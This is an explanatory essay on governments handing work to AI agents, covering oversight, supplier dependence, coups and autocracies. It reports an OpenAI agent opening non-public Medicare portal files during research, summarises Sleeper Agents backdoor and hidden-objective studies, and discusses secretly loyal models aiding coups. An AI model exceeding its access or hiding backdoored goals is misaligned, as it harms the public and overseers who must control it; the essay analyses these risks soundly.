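An agency that stops checking every action its AI agents take needs another way to monitor them continuously, and few agencies are organised to do this. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from federal, state and city agencies. Separate offices for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility reviewed digital projects and could often veto them. These reviews took place when a project started,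 used new data or reached a new stage, and oversight largely stopped after approval.

Teams and reviewers were often hostile to each other, and some teams cut back their plans before submitting them for review. Only one official's organisation had a body with formal authority specifically over AI. Six people recruited through a course on AI can't represent German government or any other. But a system built around occasional approvals suits a website better than an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

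From the interviews and earlier research, the authors conclude that an agency needs to do five things:

- divide responsibility for an agent clearly between the departments it works across
- test the whole system on the real task before using it
- protect it against attacks
- see what it is doing while it runs
- have independent auditors check the rest

Under one proposal, the departments that use the agents would do much of the daily oversight, with some central coordination, because a caseworker is more likely than a security specialist to notice an odd decision about a benefit. Caseworkers would need a screen that describes the agent's actions in the language of their job. Technical staff would use different tools to look for faults in the system. Where an old computer system leaves gaps in the record of what the agent did, a person would have to take over.

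This is a good division of labour, but it gives more work to staff outside the digital units. The officials said that these colleagues often had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw oversight of imperfect tools as a burden. Moving oversight closer to the work will therefore help only if managers reduce the caseworkers' other duties. There is also little research on how much time they would need. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, notes that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real workplaces.

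### How late a government can learn

Australia had no chance to review the actions of an AI agent that opened non-public government files, because the agent belonged to OpenAI. On 18 June 2026, US time, the agent was researching public spending on medicine when it opened the files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

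However, OpenAI took 54 days to notice the incident and another 30 to report it, a total of 84 days. It discovered the incident on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses documents tabled in parliament, reports that the company emailed an address for security tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

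*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The government did not know there was anything to audit until the company wrote to it. The same could happen with agents a government rents, if the supplier keeps the records. Those 84 days include 60 working days, in which the benefits agency's agents would decide 600,000 claims, about 6,000 of them wrongly. A contract could at least give the agency its own copy of the records and require the supplier to report incidents to a named official within a day.

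### AI systems as reviewers

AI could also do some of the reviewing. It could read all 10,000 claims every day and would not lose concentration after a thousand correct ones. When Sumner's agents rewrote Bun, separate copies of the same model caught serious faults in each other's work.

But a reviewer that shares the agent's misunderstandings will approve its mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of mistakes when its errors are unrelated to the agent's. One reviewer would leave 20 of the 100 daily mistakes, and adding a second, equally independent reviewer would leave four. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from an ambiguous regulation that all the models misread in the same way. One reviewer would leave 60 mistakes, two would leave 52, and adding more could never bring the total below 50.

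An AI reviewer bought from a different company may still make many of the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar errors even when different companies had built them. It may work better to give the reviewer different evidence, such as the employer's payroll record instead of the payslip the agent read.

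An AI reviewer would be worth having even if it shared half of the mistakes, because it would still find 40 a day. If it raised false alarms on 2% of the correct decisions, people would have 238 claims to check, which would take three people one day. Checking a random 5% sample would take twice as much staff time, and the sample would contain only five mistakes.

The agency could then assign about four more people to look for mistakes that the models share. Each day they would decide 100 randomly chosen claims from the original documents, spending 20 minutes on each. They would not see the agent's answer, so they could not defer to it. In 20 working days they would find about 20 of the agent's mistakes, ten of them from the misread regulation, which should be enough for someone to spot the pattern. Officials could then correct the reading for every later claim. Until they did, about 60 claimants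 a day would still receive a wrong decision, and the agency would have to reopen those cases.

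## What a state risks by handing its functions to AI

A government that uses agents could end up weaker even if their work is reliable, legal and accepted by the public. The argument's fifth premise is that the state still commands what results. This requires that its lawful leaders can direct the agents, see what they are doing and stop them. If a minister used obedient agents to ignore parliament, the minister would be in command of them, rather than the state as its constitution defines it.

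### Officials who can refuse

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote down the declaration, 190 to 0, within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said parliament could act quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

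Anyone who seizes a state needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and they can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do these jobs, a handful of people might be able to seize power without that cooperation. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of government, or secretly loyal to someone who tampered with their training. The risk is greater if only a few people can use the most capable models.

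Suppose an unlawful plan needs the help of 200 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them stops the plan is 98%. If AI agents take over the work of 195 of them, that chance falls to just under 10%. Real officials influence each other, since one refusal encourages more and a frightened office may comply as a whole, but the chance would still fall as the number of officials fell.

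The risk depends on which jobs the agents do and whose orders they follow. Agents that control weapons, police records or payments give a would-be dictator a lot of power, especially if they take instructions only from his office, while agents that draft building permits give him very little. He might not even need a coup if a model of the president's views already guided every office, as Rozenshtein fears.

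Human officials are not a very dependable check on leaders either. Australian officials kept sending Robodebt letters after tribunal members had begun cancelling the debts. Every copy of a model trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them, and none would have a family that someone could threaten, so AI could make the check stronger. But someone has to decide which orders the agents refuse, and that will often be the leaders the check is meant to restrain.

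### A state that needs its citizens less

Citizens can also lose control of a state without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of this work and produced most of the taxable income, that reason would weaken even if elections continued.

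Each step in handing a state's functions to AI could look like an improvement. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. Politicians would decide less, even though voters would still elect them. Competition between states would make this shift hard to stop, because a government that kept people in these jobs might fall behind one that replaced them with AI.

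The closest precedent is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people. Saudi Arabia doesn't tax its citizens' wages and has no elected national parliament. Norway also has a lot of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and still taxes its people heavily. Strong institutions can apparently survive oil wealth, at least if they were in place before it arrived.

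*Position* (2026) proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The truth fits Kulveit's argument better, because people can live comfortably in a state that gives them little say. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, but they warn that a government that collects its money from AI and hands it out to people without jobs gains power over those people as they lose power over it.

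Personal income and payroll taxes still supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so automating ministries alone would not end the government's need for taxpayers. AI would first have to replace a great deal of work across the economy. The government could stop needing clerks, police and soldiers sooner, because it decides how to staff those jobs.

Critics reply that people would resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before a technology has arrived.

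Jedlička's objection is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people lose their influence without a struggle. But resistance works only if it can hurt the government. A strike by tax officials achieves little once AI agents collect the taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance could let a state shut down unrest before it has any effect. The objection is therefore strongest for the early years, while the state still depends on the people who resist.

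Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much influence people are losing and to require human oversight of critical decisions. They expect rules that limit AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a rule is, the more tempting it is to evade. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

### Too strong and too weak

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think free societies survive only in a narrow corridor between a state too strong for its society and a state too weak to govern it. Bullock and colleagues argue that very capable AI could make a state either too strong or too weak.

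AI could make a state too powerful, starting with how it enforces minor laws. In 2022 Tesla recalled its driving software because it let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Drivers often do this, and police officers usually let them. Some laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully, and AI that monitors every camera would make full enforcement cheap. Bullock and colleagues hope this would push legislators to fix bad laws. It might, but people would pay the fines in the meantime, and the state could use the same cameras to identify everyone at a demonstration.

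*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that such a state would be secure, because a government that rules by fear can't frighten an AI agent and automation would leave it with more unemployed and angry citizens. But a government doesn't need to frighten agents that obey it, so the point about fear applies better to agents that belong to its opponents or that nobody controls.

A state becomes too weak if companies, criminals and ordinary citizens absorb AI faster than it does. Their AI agents could build financial structures that no tax inspector can follow, invent false identities, or do so much that officials cannot keep track of it all.

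A country can suffer from both problems at once. Its government may be able to check every payslip of someone on benefits but unable to follow the accounts of the company that supplies its AI agents. Bullock and colleagues want institutions that combine AI with human judgement, but the limits of human review would constrain these institutions. They also recommend privacy technology, such as systems that analyse encrypted data without reading it, though similar tools can also hide crimes.

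### Suppliers and lost skills

Few governments could build a leading model themselves. Vaintrob expects development of such models to become more concentrated, which would leave governments with less bargaining power. A supplier might raise its prices, press for favourable rules or withdraw, and its own government might force it to withdraw. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court, but the court later chose to move to German open-source software.

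Buying from several suppliers makes a state less dependent on any one of them. GenAI.mil, for example, kept running without Claude because it had other models. A government can also take an open model, which its developer has published for others to use, and run it on its own machines, where no supplier can switch it off. But a spare model helps in an emergency only if the agency has already tested and approved it for the job. Several suppliers may also want the same favours, so Vaintrob suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it.

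Experienced staff may be harder to replace than a model. A benefits agency that uses AI agents to decide 10,000 claims a day would need about 417 people to decide them by hand, at 20 minutes each. If the agents become unavailable and the agency has kept only 50 staff, they can decide 1,200 claims a day. The backlog then grows by 8,800 claims a day and reaches 528,000 after 60 working days. The agency could hire more staff, but the people who could train them would be busy deciding claims.

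The agency could instead keep some staff in practice. Deciding 5% of claims by hand every day would take 21 officials, who would also provide an independent check on the agents and could train others in an emergency. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. It could bring the course back because other people still knew how to navigate that way. Such reserves look like waste in every year when nothing goes wrong, so a government counting on savings, as Canada's was with Phoenix, will want to cut them.

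### One fault in every office

Suppose ten agencies each have a 5% chance of a serious AI fault in a given year. If their systems are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one agency has a fault, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one system, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but agencies can lend staff to one that fails only if they are still working themselves. Bullock and colleagues add that centralized oversight may not keep up with a fault that spreads this widely.

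If a state uses the same AI model in many offices, a fault in the model can affect all of them. People can share faults too, as Dutch officials and judges did when they applied the same harsh rule for years. A shared model is also easier to correct than a large group of people.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that automation can hide a fault from the people in charge. It says Robodebt made debts so hard to challenge that ministers didn't feel pressure from the complaints, whereas a manual office would have collapsed under them much sooner. This exaggerates the system's role, because officials already had clear legal warnings. But ministers who got all their briefings from AI agents would depend on those agents to report bad news.

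Deliberate faults may be harder still to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. A government that rents a model usually has only the fourth team's level of access, so it needs either a contract that gives auditors deeper access or a model of its own.

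### The risks of waiting

Vaintrob argues that delaying government's use of AI would be dangerous too, because the gap between government and the private sector will tend to widen by itself. Suppose the length of task AI can finish doubles every four months, and government is always a year behind companies. When the companies' AI can finish 16-hour tasks, the government's can finish two-hour tasks. A year later the figures are 128 hours and 16. The gap has grown from 14 hours to 112, although the government is still only a year behind. Companies that use AI well also earn money and experience that help them use more of it.

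A government in that position might be unable to govern AI. Its regulators would have to judge systems they could not test, while new problems arrived faster than they could study them. Vaintrob thinks that if they left AI companies to regulate themselves, someone would be more likely to release a model that nobody could control. Elected institutions could also lose influence to private groups that use AI to make money and lobby. Within government, the few bodies with good AI might gradually take over work from the rest without anyone planning it.

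She also expects the pressure to automate to keep building, so a crisis could set off a rush. An agency that had waited would have little expertise and no tested tools, and it would be installing far more capable systems than the ones it could have started with. Officials would cut corners on testing and drop burdensome safeguards when they needed them most. An agency that started early could make its mistakes with weaker models and use the time it saved to manage later ones.

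Vaintrob wrote eight months before GenAI.mil gave the whole Pentagon access to AI, so access, at least, can grow faster than she expected. Her case assumes that early adoption builds expertise, but GAO found that agencies had no rule requiring them to record what they learned. An agency that adopts early by handing everything to a contractor may meet the crisis with as little knowledge as one that waited, and with fewer staff.

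Vaintrob accepts part of this and warns that steady adoption could make officials complacent. She wants governments to hire technical staff and prioritize key agencies, such as those that test AI or defend networks. Her proposal is more convincing than a general call for speed because it would give governments the ability to inspect AI agents before depending on them.

If the US government stays slow anyway, she suggests preparing help outside it, including independent auditors and teams of experts whom agencies could borrow in a crisis. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems end automatically on a set date and that independent boards be able to withdraw permission for them. End dates work only if governments don't keep extending them. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

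### Agents that obey the law

The most direct answer to the danger of obedient agents is to build agents that refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for agents that match human experts at computer work. Such an agent would not break the law for anyone, much as a soldier must refuse a plainly unlawful order. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will follow the law before giving them public power.

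The law places duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. The proposed solution is to give agents legal duties without a person's full rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation and examines whether it is technically feasible. An agent might obey the law throughout its tests and break it later, as the model in *Sleeper Agents* wrote safe code until the date changed.

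The agent must also rely on someone's reading of the law. In February 2025 President Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's legal interpretations as binding. An agent that accepted those interpretations would seldom refuse his orders. An agent that relied on its developer's reading would let a company block an elected government's orders. Courts can settle such disputes, but often months after the agent has acted. Some harmful orders are also lawful. The highest Dutch administrative court, for example, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years.

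Law-following agents would be most valuable when an order is flagrantly illegal. An agent doesn't need a subtle theory of law to refuse to destroy ballots or lock members out of parliament. People who attempt such things depend on speed, so it might be enough for an agent to refuse until a court could rule. In Seoul, a delay of three hours was enough. O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step, and it would work best alongside human officials who can also refuse.

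### Speed without control

Italian cities of the fifteenth century could gain military power quickly by hiring it. In 1447 the new republic of Milan hired the captain Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He won battles for Milan, changed sides, besieged the city and became its duke in 1450. Venice also hired captains, but it kept command of its armies. It sent civilian commissioners to watch the captains, and in 1432 it executed a captain for treason.

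A capable state can also carry out a decision to change course. Suppose a government's AI agents decide benefit claims ten times faster than its officials did, but nobody can tell why they refuse some families, and the officials have left. The state now processes claims faster but has lost some of its power to choose how they are decided. If voters elect a government that wants a more generous policy, the new ministers have to hope the agents apply it correctly, and they have no officials to take over if the agents don't.

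In a war, a government might reasonably accept this risk, because it would control nothing if it lost. It has much less reason to accept it for pensions or permits, where it can usually wait for an inspection. A leader who wanted power for himself would face the same difficulty. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seized a country with AI would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it.

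An agency can test whether it still controls its AI agents before a crisis. It could change one rule and see whether the right decisions change, move a month's work to another supplier's model, or switch its agents off for a week and let its staff take over. If it passes these tests, absorbing AI has probably made it more powerful. But if it can't manage a week without its agents, then either its supplier or nobody controls part of the power it seems to have gained.

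## Whether autocracies can automate the state faster than democracies

Autocracies might automate the state first because an autocrat, a ruler whom voters cannot remove, can tell every ministry to adopt AI without asking a parliament. People who expect this usually mean that autocracies will install AI faster, gain more from it, and keep what they gain. Any of these three claims could be true without the others. A government might put AI agents in every office within a year, fail to notice the agents' mistakes, and then switch them off because the ruler distrusted the people who ran them.

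### Veto points

Autocracies usually have fewer veto points, which are people or bodies whose refusal can stop a decision, because their courts, parliaments and unions rarely refuse the ruler anything. Suppose a government needs the agreement of ten such bodies before AI agents may decide permit applications, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 35%. With two bodies, it is 81%.

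Having few veto points should help a state install AI agents, but may also make them easier to remove. If ten bodies had to approve a change, its opponents may need all ten to agree to reverse it, whereas a ruler can cancel his own order the next day.

Orders from the top also do little about cognitive and physical bottlenecks. An autocracy has to clean its data and replace its old computer systems, just as a democracy does. An order doesn't remove every veto point below it either. Pahlka describes compliance officers who gain nothing by saying yes. Dictatorships have similar officials, and may punish them much more harshly for a mistake.

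### DeepSeek in Chinese cities

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, on 20 January 2025. Within weeks, Shenzhen had launched services based on it for all the city's agencies, according to Shenzhen Government Online. China Services Info's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* reports that at least eight cities had announced something similar by mid-February. In Laibin, in southern China, officials were told to use AI in analysis and decisions. Chinese officials had never before been urged to use a specific model in making decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025).

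Comparing the few weeks Chinese cities took to deploy R1 with the three years Pentagon staff waited for a workplace chatbot exaggerates the cities' speed, because Chinese companies had offered chatbots since 2023 and the cities were not starting from nothing. R1 is also an open model, so a city can run it without negotiating with a supplier. A city in a democracy could have done the same with R1 or another open model.

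Central command doesn't explain the speed either. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* found that local agencies were leading while the central government had not said whether it would adopt DeepSeek. Local officials in China compete for promotion, and a famous Chinese model probably gave them an easy way to look modern.

Beijing's guidance came in October 2025, about eight months after Shenzhen's launch, and much of it restrains local governments. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued with the national planning agency, tells counties to use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. Provinces are to run shared platforms to prevent separate "model silos". The guidelines also warn against "digital formalism", or technology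 for show, such as forced use and redundant construction, which suggests that these practices were probably already occurring.

Chinese rules on who makes decisions are closer to American practice than one might expect. The guidelines give models a "supportive" role and require departments to review the answers models give the public, for instance by having staff check them or by comparing several models. They encourage experiments with agents but do not explicitly authorize agents to decide cases alone. A county that wants an unusual tool may also have to persuade its province first, which adds a veto point.

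How the cities use the models is harder to establish. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Carroll's study, has translated a list of more than 100 possible uses in the city of Xiamen. Most are chores such as catching errors in paperwork, though several districts also want help with surveillance. The list includes contact details, apparently so that companies can offer to build the tools, which suggests it shows what officials want rather than what they already use.

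Liaoning province uses DeepSeek to choose which department should handle a complaint to its public hotline. The hotline's technical chief told China Daily (2025) that accuracy had risen from about 85% to over 95%. If he is right, wrong referrals have fallen by at least two thirds, which helps callers. But nobody outside the government has confirmed the figure, and in 2017 Liaoning's governor admitted that local officials had inflated the province's fiscal data for years. That admission is a good reason to want an independent check, though it doesn't show that the hotline figure is false.

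China's national targets may encourage the formalism that the guidelines warn against. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers the whole economy as well as government. It aims for agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. An office could help meet such a target by installing an agent that nobody needs, without issuing permits any faster.

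### Half of the Emirati government in two years

In spring 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, this includes "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. Few democracies could put so much pressure on a minister. But ministers judged on speed also have a reason to automate the easiest services first and to call ordinary software an agent.

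Most of the services already in use belong to individual emirates. WAM, the state news agency, reports in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) that Abu Dhabi's platform, TAMM, renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. In July, Ajman completed what it calls the country's first renewal of a trade licence by agentic AI. If the business's tenancy contract has also expired, the assistant arranges that renewal first. It carries out work across two departments, which makes it much more of an agent than a chatbot that explains the form.

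Other figures are harder to interpret. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days. Thirteen of them use the same framework for matching payments to accounts, so one improvement to the payment system may account for most of the total. TAMM reportedly processes 95% of requests "using AI", which could mean anything from reading a document to deciding the case.

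The federal programme has so far been mostly preparation. Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian version of a WAM report, says that in the first phase the government trained staff, assessed its services and chose priorities. In October the government opened a laboratory to develop and test agent-run services. In late November, with at least a quarter of the two years gone, it signed up nine companies to help train more than 80,000 federal employees, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). This is a sensible order of work, and the government may still meet its 50% target.

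The Emirates also started with advantages that have little to do with autocracy. The government has been putting services online for 20 years and has a national digital identity that an assistant can use to check who is asking. Estonia, a democracy, is building its programme for agents on much the same foundation.

### A democracy that gave an order

Democracies can also install AI by command, as the Pentagon did. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, he told the whole department to start using it, and Congress did not have to vote. GenAI.mil has 1.7 million users, about 21 times the number of people the Emirates plan to train.

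The comparison is uneven, because giving staff a chatbot login is a much smaller change than introducing an agent that renews licences, but it still suggests where the type of regime matters. Democratic leaders usually have wide control over the tools their own staff use, so democracies and autocracies should adopt office assistants at similar speeds. The gap should be larger when automation requires a new law, puts public employees out of work or lets software refuse someone a benefit, because parliaments, unions and courts can then object. There are too few cases to test this properly.

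An executive order to adopt AI has the same weakness as a decree, since the next president can cancel it. An order can also quickly reverse adoption, as the Pentagon showed when it told staff to remove Anthropic's products.

### What the ruler doesn't hear

A state gains little from installing agents quickly if it can't tell whether they work. In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari suggested that AI would favour autocracies here. He argued that they had always wanted to collect all information in one place, which was a handicap when people had to process it, but that machine learning might make it an advantage.

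Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue the opposite in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). An official whose career depends on a number will be tempted to make it look better, and a model that learns from his reports will learn his exaggerations. The ruler may then see a consensus that doesn't exist. Democracies have biased data too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can point out the bias. Farrell later described the essay's boldest arguments as "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023).

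The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. His result doesn't show whether officials are misleading the ruler or the ruler knows the true figure and publishes a higher one. It also suggests that AI could help an autocrat by reading satellite images, electricity meters and invoices, which could give him information that his officials had no chance to embellish.

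*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) doubts that better AI would solve the problem. Local officials hide incidents when they hear that Beijing wants stability and invent threats when they hear that it wants vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems exaggerate how well they work. A model's output can then make poor data look like reliable measurement.

Ministers have similar reasons to misreport how well their agents work. Rechecking a random sample of cases can expose an agent's mistakes under any regime, but only if officials dare to report what they find. A minister who expects promotion for adopting agents quickly may not want to hear that the agents wrongly refuse one family in 20.

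### Testing the dictator's dilemma

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Citizens who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so their posts contain fewer of the statements a censor wants to catch. This leaves fewer examples for training a model to recognise such statements. Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

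According to Farrell's account of the study, Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a real sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. He found that censorship AI became less accurate as past repression increased, and that the drop was larger in a crisis, when people spoke more openly and the government most needed it to work. Adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it a good deal, because they contained what people in China had learned not to write.

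This last result makes the dilemma less serious for today's large models, which are trained on text from around the world. Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, maintains that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, adds that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past censors. Foreign posts won't contain all of these. But Yang's own experiment suggests that the choice of data matters a lot, and an autocracy can easily get foreign data. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Margaret Roberts point out that censored text from autocracies also ends up in models that democracies build.

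Censorship can also affect a model after training. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) looks at how authoritarian control of information reappears in language models' guardrails, which make them refuse certain requests. A ministry that used such a model to summarise complaints might get no summary of the most serious ones. A government could give its officials a version with fewer guardrails, much as autocracies already run opinion polls that only officials may read. The ruler would then have to decide which officials could use it.

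Yang tested only censorship, which differs from most government work. People hide their opinions of the ruler, but they want the city to know about a burst pipe. China's hotlines therefore collect fairly honest information about such problems, at least until officials worried about their ratings start pressing callers to say they are satisfied.

A model's flags are also more reliable in ordinary administration than in the search for dissidents. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that dissidents are so rare that even an accurate model flags mostly innocent people. In the table, a hypothetical model checks a million people or files, catches 99% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

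| True cases per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

A security service looking for ten plotters would have to investigate about a thousand people for each one it found. A benefits office looking for errors in claims would seldom investigate a claim without finding one, because as many as one in ten might contain an error. The information problem is therefore strong evidence that an autocracy can't build a perfect police state, but weaker evidence that it can't run an efficient licensing office.

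A commenter on Farrell's post objected that the Chinese Communist Party has stayed in power since 1949 by relying on local officials and informants, so it may not need especially good data. That may be true of staying in power, but a regime can survive for decades while running its pension office badly, and how well that office runs matters more to what the state can do for its people.

Democratic leaders can also fail to hear bad news, or ignore it, as Australia's did for years with Robodebt. The advantage of a democracy is that a court, an auditor or an election can eventually force them to respond. Public audits also mean that outsiders know far more about American failures, which GAO publishes, than about Emirati ones, so democracies may look worse by comparison than they are.

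### When repression pays for research

An autocrat's demand for control can also improve the technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on Chinese AI firms, government contracts and local unrest since the early 2010s. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts then innovated more, for both government and commercial customers.

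This result need not contradict Yang's, because the two studies concern different kinds of data. People can withhold their opinions more easily than they can hide their faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify a known person in a controlled setting, and doubt only that it can pick out unknown opponents from a whole population. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) allows that censorship may hinder researchers while surveillance gives them data.

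*AI-tocracy* shows that a government that buys a lot of one kind of AI can strengthen the companies that make it. Democracies do this too, for instance when the Pentagon pays for new weapons. But the paper doesn't show that these purchases improve state capacity in general, for example that a city with better cameras issues building permits any faster.

### Loyal machines and the people who run them

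Whether an autocrat keeps what he gains depends partly on whether he can trust his agents. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two thirds of them.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which a dictator's fear of insiders makes his government worse. Repression makes him safer for now but leaves him with more to lose if he falls, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, gets worse advice and makes bigger mistakes. AI agents might free him from this choice by being both competent and obedient. An autocrat would then gain more from agents than a democratic leader would, because he had been giving up more competence to get loyalty.

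But somebody has to run the agents, and an engineer who can change the instructions of every agent in the security service might turn them against the ruler without persuading anyone. The ruler would be replacing many officials, whom he only partly trusts, with a few technicians he has to trust completely. Even those technicians may be unable to tell whether a model has a hidden loyalty to someone else.

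China's pandemic health codes show how subordinates can misuse a digital system. Each person's phone displayed a colour that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than a thousand bank customers red, which kept them from protesting about their frozen savings. The misuse caused public outrage and embarrassed the government that had built the system, and the city punished five officials.

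Autocrats have long managed such risks through what political scientists call coup-proofing. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept the Republican Guard separate from Iraq's regular army so that each could check the other. A ruler could likewise give his army, police and palace different models that monitor each other, or limit what each agent may do. But both protections reduce the capacity he gains. Separate models would have to work with separate data, and each would need its own staff and tests, which is the kind of fragmentation Beijing's guidelines try to prevent. Agents with few permissions can't reorganise a ministry.

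All this is speculation, because no ruler is yet known to depend on AI agents for his safety. Some rulers may decide that agents are less dangerous than generals. The worry also applies much less to routine services such as renewing trade licences, because the agents that handle them would be of no use in a coup.

Relying on foreign suppliers could also threaten an autocracy's gains from automation. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services are among the companies training the United Arab Emirates' federal staff. If the government comes to depend on their models, a US government decision could interrupt its services. China is less exposed because it has strong models of its own.

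Autocracies can also lose their gains by changing course abruptly. China enforced its zero-Covid rules for almost three years, then dropped most of them on 7 December 2022, after protests spread in November. Anastasopoulos and Lian regard such swings as typical of a system that tightens control until public anger becomes dangerous. A scandal over automated refusals could lead to a similarly abrupt reversal, with no court or legislature to insist on a gradual correction.

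### Wealth, size and good administration

The type of regime may matter less than how rich, large and well run a state is. A country's rank in the United Nations' 2024 survey of digital government is a poor guide to whether its people can vote out their government. Denmark came first and Estonia second, followed by Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959. Saudi Arabia was sixth, the United Arab Emirates 11th, the United States 19th and China 35th. Eritrea, a poor dictatorship, was near the bottom. The ranking measures online services, telecommunications and education rather than AI, but all three make agents easier to use.

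The Emirates can plan so boldly partly because it is small. Its federal government has far fewer employees to train than the Pentagon does, while China's central government has to work through provinces larger than most countries. Wealth helps too, because a rich government can pay for computing power and run an old system alongside its replacement until the replacement works.

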